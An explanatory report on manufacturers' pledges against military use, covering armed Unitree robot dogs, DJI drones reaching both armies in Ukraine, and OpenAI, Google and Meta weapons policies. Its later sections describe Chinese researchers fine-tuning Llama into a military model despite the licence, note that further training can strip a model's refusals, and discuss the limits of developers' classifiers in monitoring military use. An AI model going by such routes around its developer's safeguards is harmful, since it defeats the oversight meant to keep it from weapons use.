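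Other alleged links are weaker. Kharon's second investigation, in April 2026, connected Unitree to the maker of the Robot Wolf, a four-legged machine that a state-owned defence group builds for the Chinese army. Unitree had worked on a firefighting robot with a company that had signed a cooperation agreement with the Robot Wolf's maker. Most large technology companies could probably be connected to a weapon in two such steps. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) claimed that Unitree had signed a formal partnership with another company behind the Robot Wolf, but it relied on a couple of posts on Chinese websites.

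Chinese law also makes Unitree's silence hard to interpret. In March 2025 Beijing restricted what people may publish about the military. The political scientist Austin Wang told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the army's use of its robots, it "cannot disclose" this "without breaking the law". A company that knew of military use would therefore stay quiet whether or not it was honest. This seriously weakens any pledge from a Chinese manufacturer, and even a reporting duty in the letter would not have fixed the problem.

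The evidence does support the third accusation. Unitree knew before it signed that people might arm its robots, and it failed to prevent people in at least three countries from doing so. Some of them did so openly. The House committee's letter lists the seller of the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, among the American firms that resell Unitree robots, and Unitree could have found that product with a web search.

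Unitree, however, promised only to review customers when possible, not to prevent arming. Reviewing every customer would take fewer staff than the company's scale suggests. If each of its 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025 had gone to a different buyer and each check had taken an hour, about ten full-time employees could have done them all. Unitree, which took in $164 million in the first nine months of that year, could have afforded them. The main obstacle is resellers, because Unitree can't question a buyer whose name it never receives.

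Unitree also does not seem to have tried the remote disabling that Schulman had suggested in 2022. According to the House committee, security researchers reported in March 2025 that Unitree robots came with an undocumented connection to the company's servers, and they identified 1,900 connected robots. Anyone with the right key could use the connection to watch a robot's video or log in to its computer. The committee rightly presented this as a spying risk, but such a connection would also give a manufacturer much of what it needs to disable robots remotely. There is no sign that Unitree used it to look for weapons, and most owners would reasonably object if it had. An army could also avoid it by keeping its robots offline, as with Spot.

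At most, the public evidence shows that Unitree did too little to keep its robots away from people who would arm them and that, in the case of North University, it may have broken its promise to review customers. Nobody has shown that it broke its promise not to arm robots itself.

Better conduct by Unitree might not have changed much for the Chinese army. The army's recent films feature the Robot Wolf, which can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) says that such machines are "not propaganda props" and that they show how China turns commercial technology into military power. Analysts who spoke to Kharon in 2025 thought robot dogs were of limited use in battle for now. Either way, an army with its own supplier does not need Unitree's cooperation for long. A strict policy at Unitree would have made more difference to a college,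 a hobbyist or a foreign exhibitor, who have few other places to buy a walking robot for the price of a laptop.

### How Army research reached Unitree

Unitree's designs draw partly on research funded by the American military. From 2010 to 2020 the US Army Research Laboratory funded a robotics alliance of universities and companies. The leading commercial partner was the company that makes the Abrams tank, and other members included the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and Boston Dynamics.

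In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, building on DARPA-funded work at MIT, removed the heavy central gearbox and put motors in a robot's legs, which made it better at sensing and responding to the ground. MIT then made the design stronger and in 2019 presented the Mini Cheetah, a small robot that could do backflips. Months earlier Ben Katz, who helped develop it, had published a master's thesis describing its actuators, the motor units that move the legs. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies of them online.

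Martina spoke to three leading researchers from the project and a former defence official, who said that Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on this work. Katz said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says on its website that it developed its motors and controllers independently. The researchers might be inclined to see their own work in a competitor's product, but Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited both the Pennsylvania paper and MIT's earlier robots in his master's thesis in 2016, the year he started the company. He also listed defence first among the possible applications of his findings.

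Wang's thesis shows that he learned from American research, but it predates the Mini Cheetah, so it can't show that he copied that robot. Joao Ramos, who worked in the MIT laboratory that built the Mini Cheetah, thinks Unitree copied its shape and structure, but he gives the company full credit for engineering a machine it could mass-produce. None of this was underhanded, because the researchers had published their results for others to use.

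The Army Research Laboratory could have said in 2010 what DARPA said in 2013, that it was not interested in designing weapons, and kept to that for the whole programme. The Chinese army would still have ended up with a rifle on a robot that drew on the programme's results. Even a no-weapons condition in the laboratory's grants would have bound only the researchers it paid, not a student in Shanghai who read a published paper.

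Withholding the research was the only way to close this route, and doing so would have had serious drawbacks. None of the American researchers who spoke to Martina wanted to keep such work secret, and the Army laboratory also defended publication. Katz pointed out that the whole field had advanced because cheap actuators became available. A funder that publishes its results in effect gives up control over who uses them, and any no-weapons statement it makes should be read with that in mind.

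### The Pentagon's list and the import ban

The US government has responded to Unitree with its own restrictions. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named Unitree as one of 188 companies that it says support China's military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). The Department of Defense (2026) published the formal notice two days later. It had announced an almost identical list in February and then withdrawn it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

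The Pentagon called Unitree a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". eWeek's *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree* notes that it listed Alibaba and Baidu on a different ground, their ties to Chinese state bodies. The Pentagon can list a company without showing that it armed anything. The Pentagon said in its press release, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, that the Chinese army acquires technology through companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities". That description fits the university sales well, but it is a theory about how China's system works, not a finding about a particular robot.

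Unitree can still do business in the United States, because listing is not a sanction. The main effect is that the Pentagon may no longer sign contracts directly with listed companies, a ban that took effect on 30 June 2026, according to Cleary Trade Watch. Before then, the Army had sought a waiver from the rules that favour American products so that it could buy Unitree's robots. Martina reports that the waiver, from September 2023, was for two Go2s. The House committee, citing the waiver itself, says it covered two Go1s and that another waiver a year later covered a Go2. The committee's version is probably right. It is unclear whether the Army went ahead with the 2023 purchase.

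The second restriction came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise devices with radios before companies can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) put all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on a list of equipment that can't receive new authorisations. This blocks future foreign models of robot dogs and humanoids. The reasons the FCC quoted were dependence on foreign supply and the danger that someone could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. Arming robots was not among them.

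The ban also applies regardless of the maker's nationality. It would presumably cover new robots that ANYbotics makes in Switzerland, although nobody has accused that company of breaking the pledge. The Pentagon, whose Marines fired a rocket from a Go1, can exempt particular robots from the import ban if it decides that they pose no unacceptable risk.

These measures work poorly as penalties for breaking a no-weapons promise. Unitree can't get off the Pentagon's list simply by policing its resellers, and the FCC would block its new models even if no one had ever armed one. Unitree has already suffered some of the harm to its American business that might have deterred it from breaking the pledge, so its American incentive to keep the pledge is weaker than it was in 2022. Its customers in Europe and elsewhere may still care about the pledge. The measures may still make sense as protection against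 spying or as support for American manufacturers.

### Ghost Robotics, which did not sign

Ghost Robotics, based in Philadelphia, came out of the same Army-funded research as Unitree's designs. Co-founder Gavin Kenneally worked on the robot legs at the University of Pennsylvania. The company did not sign the letter, and its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs.

In October 2021, a year before the letter, a Ghost Robotics robot dog appeared in public with a rifle on its back. The gun fired 6.5mm ammunition and had a supposed range of more than 3,900 feet, according to Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*. American special forces have since considered putting weapons on robot dogs, according to White's *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*. Most of the roughly 1,000 robots Ghost has shipped went to military and government customers for surveillance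 and search, and most are presumably unarmed.

Ghost's chief executive, Jiren Parikh, told TechCrunch that the company would not dictate how government customers used its robots, but it sold them only to the United States and allied governments. Unitree, by contrast, has taken a public position on how people should use its robots but has very little control over who gets them.

Ghost's rule permits far more violence, since an allied army may put a rifle on every robot it buys, but it is much easier to keep and to check. Ghost knows the name of each customer, and an outsider who found one of its robots in a Russian unit would have good evidence that something had gone wrong. Finding an armed Go2 is weaker evidence, because the outsider can't tell whether Unitree sold it to an army, failed to question a university, or lost track of it after it went to a dealer.

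The list of armed Unitree robots is longer than Ghost's mostly because Unitree's robots are cheaper and easier to get. A Go2 sells for about $1,600 and Ghost's robot for upwards of $165,000, so an experimenter can buy a hundred Go2s for the price of one Ghost robot. The signers promised nothing about price or availability, so the longer list does not show that the pledge made things worse.

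## DJI's ban on military use of its drones

Before Unitree, another Chinese manufacturer, DJI, had blamed resellers when its products turned up with soldiers. DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's small civilian drones. It opposes any military use of its products, but its Mavic, a four-rotor drone designed for aerial photography, has been common in both the Russian and Ukrainian armies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

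### What DJI promised in April 2022

Eight weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, DJI (2022) said that it does not market or sell its products for military use and does not service products it knows are being used for military purposes. It also said that it had "unequivocally opposed attempts to attach weapons to our products" and had refused to customise its products or enable modifications for military use.

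DJI's policy covers more than the robot makers' open letter did. Using a Mavic to film enemy trenches goes against the policy even if the drone carries no weapon. On weapons, DJI only stated its opposition and promised not to take part in arming drones, so soldiers who attach a grenade to one do not put DJI in breach of its promise.

DJI says its distributors and resellers agree not to sell its drones to customers who "clearly plan to use them for military purposes", or to help modify the drones for such use, and that it will stop doing business with any that can't comply. A spokesperson said in Defense News' *Ukraine continues to snap up Chinese DJI drones for its defense* (2023) that they must also certify their compliance periodically. Because the rule covers only customers who "clearly" plan military use, a dealer doesn't have to question someone who buys ten Mavics and gives no reason.

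On 26 April, five days after the statement, DJI (2022) "temporarily" suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its compliance rules. The company said it was making a statement about its principles and not about any country (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). In March its spokesman had said only that DJI followed the law and tried to stay out of geopolitics (Prospero, *Ukraine asks DJI to make country 'no-fly' zone for Russian-operated drones*).

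The suspension was a simpler rule than the ban on military customers. DJI told distributors everywhere to refuse all buyers in Russia and Ukraine, whatever their purpose, and a dealer can check a delivery address much more easily than how a buyer plans to use a drone.

It also probably cost DJI little. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a drone developer, said in The Insider's *Chinese firms want to steer clear of war* that the Russian and Ukrainian markets were too small to matter to Chinese companies. The companies cared more about Europe and the United States, where an accusation of supporting a war could get them banned. Even a company with no objection to war would have had that reason to stop selling.

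### How the drones reached both armies

Soldiers could arm a Mavic without DJI's help. NPR (2023) reported that they adapted it to carry a grenade or another small explosive and drop it precisely into a trench or the open top of a tank. The drones cost about $2,000 or less, flew about five miles and stayed up for less than an hour. When dropping explosives, they flew at 70 to 100 metres, low enough for a decent shot with a rifle to hit them. Both armies also flew them unarmed to find infantry and correct artillery fire, and a drone that directs a howitzer may well do more damage than one carrying a grenade.

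Donations paid for many of Ukraine's drones. One appeal raised almost 61 million hryvnias in three days, and the money bought 300 Mavics with thermal cameras, according to Ukrinform's *Army of Drones*. Ukrainians abroad and their supporters gave $630,000 for 30 of DJI's larger Matrice drones, according to UNITED24's *Ukrainian World Congress has Handed Over 30 Sets of DJI Matrice 300* (2023).

In April 2024, two years after the suspension, the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency began buying Mavics itself, although DJI refused to sell them to any army. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian MoD buys DJI Mavic 3 drones for first time* reported that the agency ordered 4,000 through a public tender platform. It later ordered another 4,200, according to the ministry's *The MoD’s Lethal Defense Acquisition Agency purchased drones*.

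The best-documented route for DJI drones into Russia ran through Kazakhstan, which has no customs checks on its trade with Russia. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* (2023), an investigation by a network of reporters, traced the drones through customs and sales records. A company called Aspan Arba registered in Kazakhstan in April 2022, the month DJI suspended its business in Russia. It obtained licences to import more than 18,000 DJI drones, worth $45 million, from DJI's Dutch subsidiary. In 2022 it sent over 500 drones to a Moscow dealer with the same owner, and that dealer sold DJI drones to groups that equip Russian soldiers, one of which paid $10,800 for a single drone.

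DJI argues that, like any consumer electronics company, it cannot influence how people use all its products "once they leave our control". Unitree later made a similar argument. The argument is fair when a volunteer buys a Mavic in a German shop and drives it to Kharkiv.

DJI's answer is a poor one in the case of Aspan Arba, because DJI chose to work with that company. DJI says the cooperation began in May 2022, weeks after the suspension. Aspan Arba was then about a month old, its owner already had a large DJI dealership in Moscow, and Kazakhstan had imported almost no drones the year before. DJI should have questioned a plan to bring thousands of drones into such a small market. It did not renew the arrangement in 2023.

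Some also claim that DJI itself kept supplying Russia. Mozur, Krolik and Bradsher reported in The New York Times in March 2023 that, according to Russian customs data, the DJI subsidiary iFlight had sold drones directly to Russia. DJI said it could find no record of direct sales after 16 April 2022. The customs data went back to the start of the invasion, so both accounts could be true if the sales took place before that date.

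The website Leave Russia, which tracks foreign companies' business in the country, lists DJI as having sent batteries and cameras to a small Russian distributor through the United Arab Emirates in November and December 2022. If DJI was the sender, it broke its suspension. But trade records can list a product's manufacturer as the sender when another company shipped it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China aids Russia's war in Ukraine, trade data shows* summarises other customs data, which show a Chinese retailer delivering DJI drones directly to Russian distributors.

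### How many drones

Nobody has published a reliable total for either army. The best figures each cover one part of the supply.

| Figure | Period | Basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI made 59% of the drones a researcher could identify (OCCRP) | Invasion to spring 2023 | Faine Greenwood's database, mostly videos from social media | Flights nobody posted; she could name the model in only about half of cases |
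| Over $12 million of Chinese drones and parts went to Russia, nearly half of them DJI's (Mozur and colleagues) | First year of the invasion | Russian customs data | Unofficial imports |
| At least $14.5 million of drone equipment went from China to Russia (Defense News) | January to June 2023 | Customs data | No separate figure for DJI |
| Ukraine's defence ministry contracted for 8,200 Mavics (Ukraine's Ministry of Defense) | From April 2024 | The ministry's own contracts | Donated drones and other buyers |

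The customs figures are surely too low. Half of $12 million would buy about 2,400 drones at the average price in the Kazakh licences, and Mozur and colleagues wrote that quadcopters at the front often lasted only a few flights. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all types a month in 2023, according to RUSI's *Ukraine fears drone shortages due to China restrictions* (2023). The Kazakh licences overstate deliveries because they record what was permitted. Kazakhstan's official drone imports for 2022 came to less than $5 million.

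Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, gave the least reliable figure in October 2023, when he said that his country was buying 60% of the world's Mavics. DJI replied that he had "no insight into DJI's production numbers". That is probably true, but DJI gave no figure of its own.

### What DJI's software could and could not stop

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian vice prime minister, published a letter asking DJI to block the drones that were helping Russia. One of DJI's two relevant tools was geofencing, in which a drone's software prevents it from flying in areas on a stored map. The company replied that it could geofence Ukraine, but that this would affect every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's. It also warned that the geofence would not work on drones whose users never went online to update the map, according to Vice's *DJI has the power to control where drones can fly*.

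DJI seems to have become stricter later. Tovkach said in 2023 that the company had started blocking flights over conflict zones, and that both Russians and Ukrainians were making add-on circuit boards to trick the drones into flying anyway. He thought tricking them was getting steadily harder. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum also found that users could override DJI's flight restrictions, according to CASA's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*. A geofence might therefore stop a hobbyist or delay a small unit, but an army can afford the electronics work needed to get around it.

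The other tool was AeroScope, a detection system meant for authorities such as the police. Recent DJI drones constantly broadcast their own position and their pilot's, and an AeroScope receiver can pick up the signal from up to 50 kilometres away, as Hollister explained in *DJI drones, Ukraine, and Russia*. Police can use this form of remote identification to find someone who is flying a drone over an airport. In Ukraine, an enemy could use it to decide where to aim, and Fedorov accused DJI of letting Russia use it to target people.

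DJI said that nobody could turn the broadcast off, that it had not changed how AeroScope worked in Ukraine, and that many Ukrainian receivers still functioned. In the reply that DroneDJ (2022) printed, it also argued that this visibility was one more reason not to use its drones on military missions. According to Hollister's *DJI insisted drone-tracking AeroScope signals were encrypted*, the company had insisted that the signals were encrypted, then conceded in late April 2022 that they weren't, which meant that anyone with suitable radio equipment could read them.

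So the system made military use more dangerous without preventing it. It also gave DJI no way to enforce its policy. The drones broadcast to nearby receivers, and DJI told Fedorov that it held no data on users' locations. Even complete location data for a drone and its pilot would not show whether the drone was carrying a grenade.

Fedorov's charge that DJI was a partner in murder goes too far, because a geofence over Ukraine would also have grounded the defenders' drones. But DJI could have done more to vet its dealers without new technology.

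### The Pentagon's list in court

The Pentagon put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, more than three years before it listed Unitree. DJI objected that it was the only drone company to clearly denounce military use, and cited its suspension of business in Russia and Ukraine as proof. The Pentagon kept DJI on the list, and the company sued in October 2024.

DJI lost at first instance in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge found too little evidence for the Pentagon's claim that the Chinese state owned or controlled DJI, but accepted that DJI contributed to China's defence industry because its drones had substantial military uses. The evidence included drones that the Russian and Ukrainian militaries had modified to carry explosives. The judge called it "irrelevant"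 whether DJI's policies prohibited such use. On that reasoning, a maker's promise doesn't matter, because it can't change how useful soldiers find the product.

An appeals court reversed part of this ruling on 14 August 2026. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, rejected three of DJI's four arguments, including its complaint that the Pentagon had listed it without warning. DJI won the fourth because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons instead of reading the classified ones. The lower court must now reconsider the question. The appeals court did not discuss whether DJI's ban on military use should count in its favour.

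DJI called the decision "a significant step toward correcting an unjustified designation", according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). DJI remains on the list for now because the Pentagon named it again in June 2026, partly on new grounds such as an alleged affiliation with China's paramilitary police. Neither court found that DJI had armed a drone or broken its promise.

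### What stopping direct sales achieved

The suspension probably made drones somewhat slower to obtain and more expensive, though the evidence is thin. Mozur and colleagues reported that drone sales to Russia had slowed by March 2023, but sanctions and payment problems may explain some of that. In Ukraine, the ministry's first order cost an average of 126,900 hryvnias (roughly $3,200) for a Mavic 3E with three extra batteries and a charger. That price doesn't seem to reflect a shortage, and six or seven suppliers competed in some of the auctions, according to Odessa Journal.

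The Chinese government's controls seem to have had more effect, but not immediately. Beijing began to require export licences for heavier drones in September 2023, but Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers noticed little change in the supply of Mavics, according to the BBC report that the Ghanaian Times reprinted. A year later, China banned exports of civilian drones for military purposes (Fortune, 2024).

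In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavics to Ukraine and other European countries while still supplying Russia. A European official agreed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China blocks Mavic drone sales to Ukraine*. Ukrainian units ran short of Mavics that year, though DJI had also just stopped making the Mavic 3, which may have contributed. If Zelensky was right, the restrictions hurt Ukraine's army but not Russia's, an imbalance DJI had tried to avoid with its suspension.

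Neither the company nor the government ended the drones' use in the war. In September 2026, both sides still commonly used Mavics for reconnaissance and for dropping explosives, according to *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026).

DJI's refusal to customise its drones may have mattered more than its refusal to sell them. Both armies had to use a consumer product that could reveal its pilot's position. Laichter describes an alternative from the Ukrainian company Vyriy that has about twice the Mavic's range, according to Vyriy, and a controller that works with the Ukrainian army's battlefield software. DJI could presumably have built something similar years earlier if it had wanted to sell to armies.

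## Bans on military use at OpenAI, Google and Meta

An AI model can become part of a weapon without any change to hardware, whereas a soldier who arms a Mavic drone has to attach something to it that is visible in photographs. A user can have the model help select targets, steer an armed machine, or carry out a cyberattack, where the code it writes is the weapon.

The Pentagon has shown interest in all three. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that American forces had used a version of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the Pentagon's Maven software during the war with Iran. A Pentagon official said the software had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, though it is unclear from this figure how much Grok contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* mentions a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms that take spoken commands. Poulson reported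 that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, under a type of agreement that need not be disclosed in the government's public spending database.

Outsiders could identify Unitree's robots from a logo in a video, but they can't tell from a list of targets which AI model helped produce it. The public learned about Grok's military use only because of a lawsuit. This makes AI companies' written rules more important, but it also makes it harder to check whether the companies follow them.

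### OpenAI's usage policy

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "weapons development" or "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed "military and warfare" in a general rewrite of the policy. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

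OpenAI said it wanted the policy to be clearer. Its spokesman, Niko Felix, added that the company wanted to do some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA. The old wording seemed to forbid that, but OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive software and kept the rest of the ban.

It is also unclear how much the old ban restrained anyone. In 2023, OpenAI declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and some American military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it wasn't developing weapons, narrowly defined.

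OpenAI's defence work then grew quickly. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". In February 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, where the department wanted it for "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had spent months deliberating over whether its employees would accept this. Later that month OpenAI agreed to work on classified networks too, as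 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis point.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, still prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", the same wording as in its *Usage policies* (2025). The current policy also forbids national security uses "without our review and approval" and lets the company grant "case-by-case exceptions" to some restrictions.

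The scope of those exceptions is clearer from the principles OpenAI published in July with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI wrote that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed" and that it does not categorically exclude offensive military operations. It will not support systems that choose and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but a human does not have to approve each action as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints.

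This second loosening attracted less attention than the first. In January 2024 Felix said that any use of OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons was disallowed, "including by the military". The weapons rule is now longer, but an approved government can get permission for work that comes very close to using a weapon. OpenAI's standard on autonomous weapons is also similar to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI promises extra scrutiny for systems that automate much of the targeting process, but OpenAI will review them itself.

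### Google's 2018 pledge

OpenAI's ban applied to its customers, whereas Google's pledge restricted its own conduct. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google said it would not renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

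The pledge seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. One reason it gave was that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications, which probably contributed. Since 2021, however, Google has supplied cloud and AI services to Israel under a contract called Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) says that the customers include Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. Google could answer that injury is not the principal purpose of general-purpose tools. That may be correct, but on that reading the pledge allowed Google to give weapons makers a good deal of help.

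Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025, along with a similar one on surveillance. When AFP asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that mentioned neither promise, according to Fortune (2025). In the post, Google's *Responsible AI*, two executives gave general reasons for rewriting the principles. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI.

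The first reason has some force, because a promise about "principal purpose" is hard to apply to a model that writes poems and sorts satellite images. But that is a reason to write a better weapons clause, and Google didn't write one. The frameworks it cited are mostly about managing risk in general, so they don't replace one. The current text, Google's *Our AI Principles*, refers to international law and human rights, and its test is whether the likely benefits of a project "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Almost any project could pass that test if the company wanted it to. Senator Markey's office (2025) complained to Pichai that the rewrite raised more questions than answers.

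Google never said that the pledge was permanent, and it warned in 2018 that it might "adapt our approach as we learn over time".

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement for classified military work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing The Information, says the parties agreed that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but that Google has no "right to control or veto" what the government does. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

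Employees objected before and after the signing. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse, and by early May it had about 1,000 signatures. Unlike the Maven protests, the letter did not work. One explanation, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that after those protests Google shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation in June, and in October Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned over military contracts with the United States and Israel.

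Google still turned down some weapons work after dropping the pledge. In February 2026, a year later, it left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest following an internal ethics review, although no public promise required it to. But outsiders can no longer tell which military work the company will refuse.

### Meta's licence and the Chinese army's researchers

Meta lets people download its Llama models for free if they accept a licence and an acceptable use policy. The policy forbids using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

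In November 2024 James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military model from Llama anyway. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had described it in a paper that June. They took a Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. The result, ChatBIT, was meant to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers said it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this.

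Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. Joelle Pineau, then a research executive at Meta, doubted that 100,000 dialogues could achieve much, because developers train such models on trillions of words or word fragments.

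Meta may well be right that ChatBIT was a minor project, and there is no public evidence that the army used it in operations. But even if the project did little harm, the licence did not stop the researchers from using Llama, which they openly named in a published paper. A laboratory that didn't publish its work could have ignored the ban without anyone outside finding out.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta said it was making Llama available to American government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin. The plan probably predated the report, since Meta could hardly have arranged this with a long list of companies over a weekend. Meta later extended the offer to allied governments. For everyone else, the ban stayed in the policy, including in the version for Llama 4, released in April 2025. The ban never applied to Meta itself,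 which announced in May 2025 that it would work with Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers.

The table compares the three companies' texts.

| Company | Whose conduct the rule governs | Earlier text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers' | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" (until January 2024) | No "weapons development, procurement, or use"; national security uses need approval, and exceptions are possible (November 2026) |
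| Google | Its own | No AI for weapons or for technology mainly meant to injure people (2018) | No weapons clause (since February 2025) |
| Meta | That of anyone who downloads Llama | No "military, warfare" or "espionage" | Same ban in the Llama 4 policy (April 2025), with permission for American and allied national security users |

### Rewriting a promise and ignoring one

A promise can fail because the company changes its text, as OpenAI and Google did, or because a user ignores it while it is still in force, as the Chinese researchers did with Llama's licence.

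Anyone who saved an old policy page can compare it with the new one to see what changed. The Intercept noticed within days that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use. In its own log of policy changes, OpenAI describes the January 2024 update as making the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service, and doesn't mention that it dropped the ban.

A user who ignores a rule may leave no evidence. The wording of Meta's policy, for example, did not change when the researchers downloaded Llama.

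The two failures also need different remedies. Google was entitled to delete its pledge, so even perfect monitoring of customers would not have prevented that. A guarantee that Meta could never change its licence would not have stopped a laboratory in Beijing from breaking it. Meta did also change its own rule to allow use by some armed forces, but that had no bearing on the researchers who had already broken it.

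Strictly, Google did not breach its 2018 pledge by signing the 2026 agreement, because it had already removed the pledge. Critics often describe such a rewrite as a broken promise, and employees who had joined the company because of the pledge still had reason to feel misled. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a former research scientist who campaigned against the agreement, says that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted after the signing that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true of the 2025 principles, but it is plainly untrue of the 2018 ones.

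### What a developer can see and stop

Whether a developer can catch a user who ignores its rules depends mainly on where the model runs. OpenAI and Google host their main models, so customers send each request to computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The developer can log requests and run classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden ones. It can also close a customer's account, which ends their access to the model.

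Meta released Llama's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone who has the file can run Llama on their own computers without telling Meta. They can also train it further, as the ChatBIT researchers did, and this can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Meta cannot take the file back, and a copy of Llama keeps working indefinitely, whereas a Spot robot needs a software licence that expires. Meta could sue for breach of its licence, but a lawsuit is unlikely to deter the Chinese army.

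This is a difference between products rather than companies, because OpenAI and Google have also published weights for some of their models.

Hosting gives a developer less control over military customers than over ordinary ones. Google's employees argued in their letter that the company could not monitor its models on air-gapped classified networks, which have no outside connection. That would leave "trust us" as the only safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Biddle notes that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he didn't know whether his company's tools had played a part in one deadly American airstrike on Iran.

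OpenAI claims to have kept more control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it would run its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, with its own classifiers and security-cleared staff involved. It would not put them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as a drone's. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it verify that nobody crosses its limits, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

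Running the classifiers gives OpenAI a real advantage over Meta. But a classifier can check only the request and the answer, not how somebody uses the answer. An analyst who asks which of 40 buildings had the most vehicles outside last week might be planning a road closure or an air strike. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. That seems too confident, since Predator crews could fire at targets in Afghanistan from a car park in Virginia. Relying on a distant model would be a poor way to build an autonomous weapon, because it would be vulnerable to jamming and delay, but it would be possible.

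There is little outside evidence on oversight. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, among the contract papers Biddle obtained, has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it. The papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, which might have one.

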